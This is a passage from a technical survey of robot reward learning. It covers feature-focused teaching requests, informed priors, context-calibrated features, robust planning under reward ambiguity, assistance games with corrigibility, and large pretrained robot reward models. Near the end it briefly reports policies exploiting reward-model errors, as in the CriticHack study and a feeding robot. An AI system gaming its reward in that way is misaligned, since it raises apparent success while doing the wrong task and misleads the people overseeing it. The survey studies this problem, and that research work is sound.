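Tung and colleagues tested the method on several tasks, including a tabletop handover and a delivery robot choosing between types of terrain. The method learned more accurate rewards from fewer questions than earlier methods, and participants in a user study reported lower mental workload. An engineer still has to decide which parts of the scene the search may change. If the laptop's position isn't among them, the method still can't learn whether it matters.

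### Teaching a real arm again

Merker and colleagues also tested ASQ's requests with 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand. The researchers told them the four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from the laptop and from people. The robot already had a fixed set of demonstrations, which neglected the laptop in one task and the person in the other. In each task, participants gave three new demonstrations after each of three kinds of request. The robot gave no guidance, first showed how it would currently move, or named the neglected feature.

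| Request, and how the robot learned | Change in normalised reward |
| --- | --- |
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its current movement | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |
| Robot names the feature, but learns from all demonstrations in the same way | −0.017 |

The 0.021 gain in normalised reward is statistically clear but small, since normalised reward ranges from about 0.6 to 0.9 in the plots of the simulations with one neglected feature. Without guidance, three extra demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse.

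The last row uses the same demonstrations as the row above it, so the gain depended on the learner having information about what people had been attending to. When the researchers made the same assumption about attention for all three kinds of request, the differences between the requests were no longer significant. The study is therefore much better evidence for adjusting the learner than for the claim that naming a feature improves demonstrations. But in practice adjusting the learner and naming a feature go together, because a robot that hasn't directed someone's attention has little basis for an assumption about where it was.

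Naming the feature changed what people tried to teach. They reported emphasising it in 23 of 24 cases, and in 12 of those they emphasised nothing else. After watching the robot move, they emphasised only other features in 9 of 24 cases, so they often misjudged what the robot had got wrong.

Their demonstrations also showed that the request was ambiguous, because it named a feature without specifying what to demonstrate about it. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people moved closer to show a safe working distance, while others stayed as far away as they could. The average distance was almost the same with guidance (0.380) as without it (0.378), but the standard deviation between people rose from 0.062 to 0.137.

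### Asking for choices instead

ASQ asks for more demonstrations from someone who has already struggled to give good ones. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the same diagnosis to choose comparisons instead. They begin by correcting the belief that the demonstrations produced, which they approximate with a normal distribution:

P(w) ∝ exp(−½ (w − μ)ᵀ Λ (w − μ))

Here μ is the list of the robot's best guesses for the weights, and Λ is the precision, which is high where the robot is confident. The method sets both according to how well the person taught each feature:

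| Feature | Best guess μ | Precision Λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well taught | As learned from the demonstrations | As learned from the demonstrations |
| Neglected | 0 | 0, so the belief is flat |
| Irrelevant | 0 | High, so the weight stays near 0 |

Ten demonstrations may by chance pass closer to the apple than usual, so without a correction for irrelevant features, the robot would learn a reward for being near apples. To make this correction, a language model classifies each feature as relevant or irrelevant ten times. The more often it classifies a feature as irrelevant, the more strongly the method pulls that feature's weight towards zero.

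Flattening the robot's belief about a neglected feature lets the person's answers change it sooner. Suppose the laptop's true reward weight is 0.5, but the robot's estimate from the demonstrations is 0, give or take 0.1. If each answer is as informative as a measurement of the weight with a typical error of 0.3, the estimate will be about 0.05 after one answer and 0.26 after ten. With a flat belief, the estimate is right on average from the first answer. Flattening also makes the laptop's weight the most uncertain, so selecting questions by information gain favours those about the laptop.

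The researchers compared this informed prior with the standard method in two simulated tasks, carrying coffee and carrying a utensil near a stove. Across 20 combinations of neglected features, the informed prior scored 13.0% higher after 5 questions and 11.3% higher after 10. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after 4 questions in the stove task. A version that corrected only the irrelevant features did better than the standard method but worse than the full informed prior, so much of the gain came from discarding wrong inferences from the demonstrations about the neglected features. Choosing questions about those features without correcting the belief was also slower than using the informed prior.

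If the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discards good information and starts with a worse reward. It then has to use its questions to repair that reward.

How much comparisons teach also depends on which trajectories the robot can show. In a kitchen task with a knife, a stove and a cat, the researchers learned rewards offline from simulated trajectories and ran the best trajectories on a real arm. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the robot still carried the knife much closer to it after ten questions with the standard method than with the informed prior. When they had neglected where the blade pointed, the two methods led to similar movements, even with random questions. The blade's direction varied widely across the available trajectories, so almost any pair revealed something about it. Few trajectories avoided both the cat and the stove, so fewer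 comparisons could teach the robot to balance the two.

### When a narrow question does harm

The robot can introduce each comparison by naming the neglected feature and asking the person to focus on it. In the simulations with one neglected feature, this helped for the first few questions, but then the learned reward got worse.

A person who looks only at the laptop reveals nothing about how much it matters compared with the cup. Suppose both have a true weight of 0.7. The method requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1. As she keeps choosing the path farther from the laptop, the robot raises the laptop's weight to, say, 0.9, which leaves at most 0.44 for the cup. To gain the same distance from the laptop, the robot will then tilt the cup about twice as much as she would accept. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot learns, but haven't tested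 when or how to do so.

In a user study with 12 new participants, however, the instruction still helped after ten questions. The researchers tested the standard and informed priors with and without the instruction, on tasks in which either the laptop or the person had been neglected. The informed prior and the instruction each improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and using both worked best. The results may differ from the simulations because a simulated person without instructions weighs all the features correctly, while a real person watching two moving arms may miss some.

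People found the questions easier to answer with the instruction, but they didn't clearly prefer it. One said she liked balancing the features herself. If she kept doing this, the robot could learn the wrong thing from her answers, because it treats them as comparisons of the named feature alone. A path she chose because it kept the cup upright would count as evidence about the laptop.

Neither user study tested the whole procedure with real people. In both, the researchers gave the robot the correct neglected feature, so the results don't show how well it would have found that feature itself. The original demonstrations in the comparison study came from a simulated person. The researchers also set the goals and judged the learned rewards against a true reward they had chosen, so participants weren't teaching personal preferences. The simulations did use the robot's own diagnosis of the neglected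 feature, but the simulated people behaved as the learner's model assumes.

### How much work teaching takes

Comparisons require much less physical effort than guiding an arm. On a standard workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, people rated the physical demand at 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Without physical demand, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7, so choosing between movements seems to take about as much thought as demonstrating one.

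These ratings come from two separate groups of 12 people. One group answered 20 questions on a screen, and the other gave six demonstrations on a real arm. The comparison doesn't show which method teaches more for the same effort.

Explanations reduced workload in the comparison study, from about 25 to 17, but made no significant difference to it in the demonstration study. Merker and colleagues suggest the lack of difference may be because guiding the arm takes the same physical effort whatever the person is thinking about. In the demonstration study, five people preferred that the robot name the feature, five preferred that it show its movement, and two preferred no guidance.

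The form of the answer can also affect how easy a question is to answer. In the study from *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, people found it slightly but consistently easier to choose one of two options or answer "About Equal" than to rate how much better one option was.

To learn what people dislike, the robot has to show them bad movements, such as swinging a knife towards someone. Showing these on a screen avoids the danger of running them on a real arm. If a safety filter removed them instead, people would see only acceptable behaviour, and the learned reward might rate unacceptable behaviour too highly.

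### Learning when a feature matters

A feature can also vary because its importance depends on the situation. Someone who carries a full mug well around a laptop but moves an empty one straight across may be paying close attention to the laptop every time. ASQ would probably flag the distance to the laptop as neglected, but asking about that distance wouldn't tell the robot that the answer depends on whether the mug is full.

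In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) learn how the situation changes each feature before learning the reward. A calibrated feature takes the ordinary feature and the full state and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how well the robot respects that feature. Suppose a robot arm could pass a stove at a distance of 0.2 or 0.8. If the stove is hot, the calibrated values might be 0.1 and 0.9. If it is off, both should be 1, so the distance doesn't affect the choice, whatever weight the reward gives it.

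To learn these values, the robot shows the person two states and asks which one better respects a feature, such as distance to the stove. She can also answer that they are equal, which is how the robot learns that being close to a cold stove is as good as being far away. The robot trains a small neural network for each feature on these answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula. It then learns a weighted sum of the calibrated features from ordinary preference comparisons, and can reuse the same features for another person's weights or a new task.

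The researchers tested this in simulation with a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness and a utensil of varying sharpness. They compared it with networks that had to learn the effects of context from ordinary comparisons. Each approach used 100 preparatory questions when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three. The table shows pairwise accuracy on rewards not used in preparation.

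| Task and features affected by context | Calibrated, 5 comparisons | Best alternative, 5 comparisons | Calibrated, 10 comparisons | Best alternative, 10 comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block, stove distance only | 80.2% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Block, all three | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup, all three | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil, all three | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

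Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method needed a tenth as many comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. That count excludes the preparatory questions. The largest gaps between their method and the alternatives also come from tests in which the researchers specified which feature depended on context, so all 100 questions could be about that feature.

Twelve people then taught their own preferences for how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how the stove's heat should affect the robot's distance from it. They answered 100 questions about each, which the researchers expected to take 8 to 10 minutes. They then rated how well the learned features matched their preferences, on a scale from 4 to 28, without knowing how many answers each result was based on. The original features averaged 12.3, and the calibrated ones averaged 19.4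 with 25 answers, 22.3 with 50 and 22.7 with 100. Fifty questions per feature may therefore be enough, although people judged pictures of the learned values and not a robot's behaviour.

Participants' preferences varied more than the examples might suggest. Seven people described roughly the same rule, that the robot should stay farther from the stove as the stove gets hotter. The other five each wanted something different. One wanted the arm to keep out of a circle around the stove whatever the context, and another made an exception when the robot held a spatula. A language model's guess about what a typical person wants would have been wrong in some detail for these five.

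The simulated features often didn't learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off or the cup is empty, which is the case that motivates the method. The researchers attribute this to random sampling, which can miss important situations. In the simulation, the stove's heat could take any value from 0 to 1, so a completely cold stove would almost never have appeared in a question. In the user study, the heat had only eight possible values, one of which was off, and the problem didn't appear.

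The method also needs the state to include the stove's heat and the mug's contents. In the simulations, the stove, laptop and person were always in the same places. Each network received the gripper's position as well as its distance from the stove, so it could have learned which parts of the room to avoid instead of how far to stay from a hot stove. Testing the features with the stove in a different place would show which it had learned.

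## Acting while several rewards still fit the data

Even after demonstrations, comparisons and questions, several rewards may still fit everything the robot has observed, and it has to act without knowing which is right. It can commit to the most likely reward, maximise the average over the plausible rewards, or choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable one.

In the table example, the laptop always stood at the left edge during teaching. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that the person cares about distance from the laptop, and 0.2 to the hypothesis that she cares about distance from the edge. Somebody then moves the laptop, and the robot can take one of three routes.

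| Route | Reward if she cares about the laptop | Reward if she cares about the edge | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.2 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| Wide | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

A robot that commits to the more likely reward goes left, and so does one that maximises the average reward. A robot that guards against the worst case takes the wide route. If the robot is less sure, and the probability of the laptop reward is only 0.6, one that commits still goes left, for an average reward of 0.56, but one that maximises the average takes the wide route.

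Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the data, then plan as if it were the true one.

Averaging uses the probabilities, but it doesn't make the robot cautious. A route's average reward equals its reward under the average weights, here (0.8, 0.2), so the robot plans as if it were certain of those weights. It would choose a gamble worth 0.68 on average over a guaranteed 0.67.

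### What the worst case is measured against

Worst-case planning can choose a different route when a constant is added to one candidate's rewards. Adding 1 to every route's reward under the edge candidate would not change what a person with that reward does. But it raises the left route's worst case from 0.2 to 0.8, while the wide route's stays at 0.6, so the robot now goes left. Averaging has a similar problem with scale. If the edge candidate's rewards were ten times as large, the right route would have the highest average.

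Measuring regret removes the problem with added constants, because it compares each route with the best route under the same reward. Whatever constant we add, the left route's regret is 0 under one reward and 0.6 under the other, and the wide route's is 0.2 under both. Another remedy is to subtract the reward of some reference behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) tried several references in *Inverse Reward Design* and got the best results with the robot's average behaviour in training, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

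### A written reward is also only evidence

That paper starts from an engineer who writes the reward herself. She tests her robot on grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. Her reward assigns lava an arbitrary value, because she never thought about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what she wants, and only for the environment she had in mind:

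P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

Here w̃ is the list of weights she wrote and w is the list she should have written. φ̃ is the list of average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. The robot uses this formula to infer plausible values of w from w̃. Since the training environment has no lava, the lava entry of φ̃ is zero, and every weight on lava explains her choice equally well.

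One way to approximate this inference is to run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the behaviour the robot would show in training under the written reward, as if a person had demonstrated it β times. A written reward therefore has much the same gaps as demonstrations from the training environment.

A robot that represents several possible rewards also needs a planner that takes the uncertainty into account. Suppose the weight on lava could be −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, and a shortcut across one lava cell otherwise raises the reward by 2. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximises the average reward drives across. A robot that plans for the worst case uses −10 and goes round.

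Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design with a worst-case planner on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava sensor and instead received 50 noisy numbers, with a different pattern for each type of terrain. The engineer's reward covered only dirt, grass and the target. The robot still entered lava much less often than one that maximised the engineer's reward as written. All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

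Another version resembles the problem with the laptop and the edge. Two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain throughout training but different readings for lava, which one of them registered as the target. The literal robot could drive to the lava, whereas the cautious one went to a target that both sensors identified as one. None of these tests involved real engineers, and the model assumes that an engineer's mistakes follow a simple random pattern.

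### Setting the amount of caution

A planner that guards against the worst case ignores how unlikely that case is. Suppose delivering a coffee is worth 1, and every route passes some object on the table. There is a 1% chance that the person minds this, which would subtract 3 from the value. Delivering is worth 0.97 on average but −2 in the worst case, so a worst-case planner leaves the coffee where it is and gets 0.

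Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, offer a compromise called BROIL. It chooses the policy that maximises

λ · average + (1 − λ) · CVaR

CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. For the coffee, the worst 5% consists of the 1% of cases in which the person objects and 4% in which she doesn't, so the CVaR is (0.01 × (−2) + 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = 0.4. That is more than 0, so the robot delivers the coffee even if λ is 0. In the route example, if CVaR covers the worst 20%, the robot goes left when λ is above 0.83 and takes the wide route when it is below.

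The first experiment involved maintaining a machine that ages through four states. Replacing parts is expensive, while doing nothing is usually cheap but occasionally very costly. The policy never replaced parts when λ was 1. When λ was 0, it always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before that. Intermediate values of λ slightly reduced average reward but greatly improved results in the worst 1% of cases.

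In the second experiment, a single demonstration crossed a grid of white cells and avoided the red ones. It showed some preference for white, but not how bad red was or what to do in a corner the demonstrator never visited. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 plausible rewards. The policy for the average reward took a shortcut through red. The policy with the best CVaR also went through red, at a different place, because white cells might have negative rewards too and a detour would cross more of them. The robot avoided red completely only when the researchers set λ to 0 and measured each policy against the demonstrator's performance, so the result depended on the reference point as well as the amount of caution.

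BROIL can compute the best policy efficiently when there are finitely many states and actions and the robot knows the effects of its actions. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous movements with unknown effects. Both versions need probabilities for the candidate rewards, which take a lot of computation in complex tasks, and somebody has to choose λ. Brown and colleagues say that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety.

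### Guarantees without probabilities

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the robot knows only which rewards fit, not how probable each one is. They choose the output x with the smallest worst-case loss:

minimise over x: max L(r, x) over all rewards r that fit

When the output is a policy, L is its regret. In the route example, minimising worst-case regret picks the wide route, with a worst-case regret of 0.2, and would do so even if the edge reward were extremely unlikely. The remaining worst-case loss also measures how far the data fall short for the task, whereas Skalse and colleagues' test shows only whether an ambiguity could do harm.

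The Rob-ReL algorithm solves a narrower problem than planning. It estimates how much more reward one given policy earns than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences, m and M, among the rewards that fit the data, and returns their midpoint, so the error is at most (M − m)/2.

The guarantee requires that the true reward is among those that fit, and that at least one reward satisfies every piece of feedback with some margin ξ. The second condition fails if the learner assumes a demonstrator is perfectly optimal, because no reward can make her better than optimal, so the learner must allow for some error. If both conditions hold, enough data will bring Rob-ReL's error as close as we like to the lowest possible worst-case error. The amount of data in the bound grows with 1/ξ², so halving the margin requires about four times as much data.

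The one experiment is small. A simulated person, Alice, values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2, and her true preference for one driving policy over another is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that still fit put this preference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. That range includes zero, so the feedback didn't show which policy Alice preferred. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm returned 0.20, with an error of at most 0.82, while a learner that picked an arbitrary fitting reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

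### What caution cannot fix

Caution makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would go round an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it goes round lava. Standing still is also dangerous or useless in some tasks, and Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

None of these methods helps if the true reward was never among the candidates. Suppose the person cares about distance from the cat, which is asleep beside the wide route. That route would score 0.1, but the robot would still calculate a worst case of 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the same problem if their robot described terrain only by its colour values. It could then drive into lava despite being cautious about every reward it can represent.

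### When a question is worth its cost

If the robot could ask the person which distance she cares about, and she always answered correctly, it would get 0.8 whichever answer she gave. Without asking, it gets 0.68 on average, so asking is worth 0.12. If she answered correctly only 80% of the time, asking would be worth only 0.03. If she then answered "the edge", the robot would consider both rewards equally likely and take the wide route.

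This value differs from information gain, which robots often use to choose questions. If a fourth route scored 0.8 on both distances, a reliable answer would still provide 0.72 bits of information, but it would have no value because the robot would take that route whatever the answer was.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for deciding when an assistant built on a language model should ask the user a question. REVOIR lists possible intents and simulates the user's answers under each. It asks only if the expected reward after the answer, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the expected reward of acting now.

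Acting is worth more if the person can correct the robot afterwards. If answering a question lowers the reward by 0.1, asking yields 0.70, compared with 0.68 for going left. But if she can redirect the arm to the right route and each correction lowers the reward by 0.3, going left yields 0.74, because she needs to intervene only 20% of the time. The robot should then act without asking, provided that the correction comes before the coffee spills.

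In a text simulation of cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR was the only method that asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers.

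Language models simulated the users in these experiments. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people check some of the models' replies, but no real users answered the assistant's questions. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only when combined with another.

### Keeping the goal unknown throughout the task

In the examples so far, the robot mostly learns first and acts afterwards. An assistance game combines learning and acting. A person and a robot share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far, including the person's reactions to its own moves. It has a reason to ask, wait or accept a correction whenever doing so raises the expected true reward.

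Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing, because an assistant that doesn't know the plan places many wrong blocks early in training and loses reward for each one. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action by using a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next move, and a search procedure to choose what to do based on these predictions. With a simulated person, it built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best PPO variant, and reduced the person's actions from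 200 to 158.

The assistant also needed a realistic model of people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions. Models that assumed people build near-optimally predicted their actions badly, while models that imitated them built too slowly. Models that combined imitation with planning produced the best assistants. Participants rated the helpfulness of an assistant trained this way at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for one trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with its help than when they built alone. For example, if the assistant had built the walls too high, it could remove the extra blocks after the person broke one or two.

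So assistance games can scale to very large sets of goals, at least in this setting. But the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, and anyone could undo a wrong block. Laidlaw and colleagues propose using the same approach to train language models, but they haven't tested it.

Corrections can fail even in a tiny game if the robot starts out too confident. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks already stand on top of each other. The person wants a shape two blocks high, so her next block has to go at the side. The robot thinks she probably wants a shape three blocks high, which needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. If the robot's initial belief in the low shape is b, then after she places a block at the side it becomes

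2b / (1 + b)

The person is twice as likely to place the side block first when building the low shape, because someone building the tall shape would do so only half the time. If the robot's initial belief in the low shape, b, is 0.3, seeing the side block raises it to 0.46. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts a block on top and completes the wrong shape, even though the person had no better move available.

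The proposed remedy is for the robot to assume she chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she wanted the tall shape, she would have put her block on top, since only that shape needs a block there. The robot therefore infers from a side block that she wants the low shape, however confident it was before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games where one move can reveal the goal in this way, the robot can compute an optimal strategy quickly. They tested the approach only on simple block building, and a real person who places the side block first out of habit could mislead the robot.

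*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many rounds while the person's preference changes. With only ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are already about 30 billion pairs of fixed strategies. The paper's algorithms run in a reasonable time, and over many rounds their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's average reward. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

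This is a worst-case limit, so it doesn't contradict the good results in Minecraft. The guarantee also relies on the person following a prescribed learning algorithm and on the assistant seeing the true reward after every round. A robot carrying coffee usually doesn't see the true reward, and if it did, it could learn from that reward much of what the demonstrations left out.

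## How far reward models trained on large robot datasets generalise

Most of the methods so far learn the reward for one task from one person's demonstrations, choices or words. Another approach is to train a single network on videos of many robots doing many tasks, then use it to score attempts at tasks that weren't in its training data. Such a general-purpose reward model takes a video and an instruction, such as "put the mug in the sink", and returns a score. Nobody has to list features or teach the new task first. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, count 114 methods that use pretrained networks to judge robot behaviour. Depending on the method, the score estimates whether the task is done, how far along it is, or which of two attempts is better.

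### Where the labels come from

Progress labels cost almost nothing. If a successful demonstration has T frames, the label for frame t is simply t/T. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, train a network R to minimise

L = Σₜ (R(o₁…oₜ, z) − t/T)² + Σₜ R(o′₁…o′ₜ, z)²

Here o₁…oₜ are the frames so far and z is the instruction. The frames o′ come from a video of a different task and should score zero.

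A reward model trained only on successful videos may give high scores to failures too. ReWiND therefore makes artificial failures by playing part of a video backwards. Suppose a demonstration of picking up a cup has ten frames. ReWiND might keep the first six and then add frames five, four and three, so the progress labels rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and fall back to 0.3. The result looks roughly like a robot that reached the cup and dropped it.

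*RoboReward* grades each whole video from 1 to 5 according to its final state. It creates examples of failure by pairing a successful video with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is graded 1 if the instruction was to clean the pot. It also creates examples of partial progress by cutting videos short.

Real failures are harder to label. If a robot carries a marker most of the way to a pen holder and drops it, it is unclear how much progress it made. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to score failed attempts by training on pairs of videos. The network learns to rank a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task, and it also learns progress and success from the expert videos. Unlike in the comparisons in earlier sections, no person chooses between the two videos. The label usually follows from which recording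 the dataset lists as a success, so it contains no information about an individual's taste.

### Do the scores produce better policies?

A robot can use such a reward model to practise a task by reinforcement learning. The model scores each attempt, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. If the model also detects success, it can end each attempt automatically, and a person only has to reset the scene. In ReWiND's experiments, a person still signalled success. Engineers can also use the scores to filter recordings, choose between candidate actions or raise an alarm when a robot gets stuck.

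ReWiND was trained on five demonstrations of each of 20 simulated tasks and about 356,000 trajectories from the Open X-Embodiment collection. The researchers tested it on 17 other tasks that needed new motions, such as closing a door when training had only covered opening it. The rank correlation between its scores and the true order of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts was 0.82, against 0.47 for the best alternative. On eight unseen tasks, policies that practised using ReWiND's rewards succeeded 79% of the time, about twice the rate with the next best reward model.

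RoboReward's training set has 45,072 graded videos, and none of the test instructions appear in it. The larger of its two models was off by 0.665 grades on average, slightly less than GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model, which was off by 0.691. The larger model's error varied a lot between robots and was 1.394 grades on recordings from one two-armed robot.

Robometer's training set is larger, with over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. Its main test set contains 976 new trajectories from three institutions. These cover six embodiments, including human hands, and three of the six were new to the model. Robometer achieved a Kendall's τ (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) of 0.64, which means 82% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. RoboReward's smaller model reached 0.50, or 75%.

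All three models improved policies on real robots:

| Reward used for practice | Task | Success before | Success after | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReWiND | Average of five tasks with two arms | 12% | 68% | 10% with an earlier reward model |
| RoboReward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | 50% | 75% with human rewards |
| RoboReward | Open a drawer | 10% | 80% | 90% with human rewards |
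| Robometer | One-stage task | 20% | 85% | 55% with RoboReward |
| Robometer | Two-stage task | 20% | 70% | 20% with RoboReward |

Each result in the last four rows comes from 20 attempts, so 85% against 55% is 17 successes against 11. The outcome also depends on the starting policy. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that ReWiND didn't help a policy that confidently did the wrong task. RoboReward fell short because, according to Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, it often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

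The gains depend on more than dataset size. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues left out the simulator demonstrations and trained ReWiND only on other robots' data, its correlation with the true order of attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.18. An enlarged ReWiND network trained on Robometer's million trajectories reached a τ of only 0.01 on the new scenes. Robometer started from a network pretrained on images and text, and that pretraining seems to have mattered at least as much as the robot data.

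### A clock would pass the usual test

Researchers often test these models using value-order correlation, which checks whether a model's scores rise steadily during a successful video. A model that returned only the frame number would pass this test perfectly.

When trained on progress labels alone, Robometer had a value-order correlation of 0.93 on new scenes, but a τ of only 0.31. Adding comparisons and failed attempts raised τ to 0.64 and the value-order correlation to 0.94. ReWiND gives its network the position of the first frame only, so that the network can't infer progress from the frame number. Supplying every position made scores follow time more closely in unseen demonstrations, but made the model worse at ranking failed and successful attempts.

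Newer benchmarks include videos in which time passes without progress. Liang, Lin and colleagues labelled 1,117 real-robot videos and tested 27 models on them. In some videos, the robot moves without achieving anything, puts an object in the wrong place, or finishes a step and then undoes it. The best models' final scores ranked whole attempts well enough for choosing or filtering recordings, but their frame-by-frame scores followed the course of the attempt more closely than the state of the task. No model indicated when the camera had missed the decisive moment.

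In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion using 2,792 test trajectories across 35 tasks. Some models tracked forward progress well but responded poorly when the robot undid its own work. Even strong models had trouble recognising when a robot had corrected a mistake. These weaknesses persisted when the researchers changed the robot or the surroundings.

The wording of the instruction can also affect the reward. ReWiND's scores varied little across four phrasings of each task, but *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (2026) reports that vision-language reward models can give the same trajectory contradictory rewards for paraphrases of one instruction.

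Training a policy on a reward model's score requires a more accurate model than choosing among recordings does, because the policy can learn to exploit the model's errors, as Tien and colleagues' feeding robot did. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite the CriticHack study, in which training against a fixed reward model could raise both the success rate and the rate of failures involving the wrong object.

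### The case for collecting bad behaviour

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that reward models give scores that are too high because they learn mostly from acceptable behaviour. In one of their videos, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl, despite an explicit instruction not to. In another, a robot pouring nuts onto a plate spills some beside it. The tested models' scores kept rising during both failures.

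Tian, Wu and Bajcsy take their main evidence from RoboArena, a project in which people at many sites run robot policies and judge the results. They compared the evaluators' rankings with those of three models: ReWiND, GPT-5 prompted to estimate progress, and Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model trained to predict progress. When the task was picking and placing objects, the models' rankings matched the evaluators' on 72% to 77% of pairs. On tasks with tools, such as wiping a whiteboard, they matched on 52% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

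These figures probably overstate how badly the best current models do. The researchers trained ReWiND on Open X-Embodiment alone, and an experiment had already shown that it ranks attempts poorly without simulator demonstrations. They didn't test Robometer, which learns from many failures. They also ranked attempts by summing the scores over all frames, which could favour slow attempts if the videos differ in length. Where evaluators would disagree, no model could agree with all of them. These limitations don't affect the evidence from the videos of the lid and the nuts.

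Reversed videos can't fill the gap, because no successful video played backwards shows a lid hitting a bowl on its way to the table. RoboReward's results suggest a similar limit. Adding artificial failures to the training data cut the smaller model's error from 1.450 to 0.845 grades on the whole benchmark, but made almost no difference on RoboArena's natural attempts (0.797 without them, 0.806 with them). Outside RoboArena, the benchmark's failures were made the same way as the training failures, which may explain part of the large gain.

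Tian, Wu and Bajcsy then gave GPT-5 examples of bad behaviour in its prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures barely helped. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on the simpler tasks. For pouring and tool use, accuracy rose by about 10% when the examples also showed how the score should change during the failure. To get those scores without labelling every frame, they sampled ten sets of scores for a pair of videos and kept one that agreed with the human preference. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the experiment shows that a few relevant failures help with a particular task, but not that a large collection of failures would make a model reliable on new ones.

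Collecting robot failures would be expensive, because a robot has to carry out each bad movement in real time and may break something or injure somebody. A language model, by comparison, can generate thousands of bad answers in parallel without hurting anyone. Laboratories also tend to discard failures, because imitation learning needs good demonstrations, and companies often keep safety-critical recordings private. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy mainly ask laboratories to keep the failures that already happen during testing. They also want better simulated failures, but only as a supplement, because simulators handle complex contact and rare events badly.

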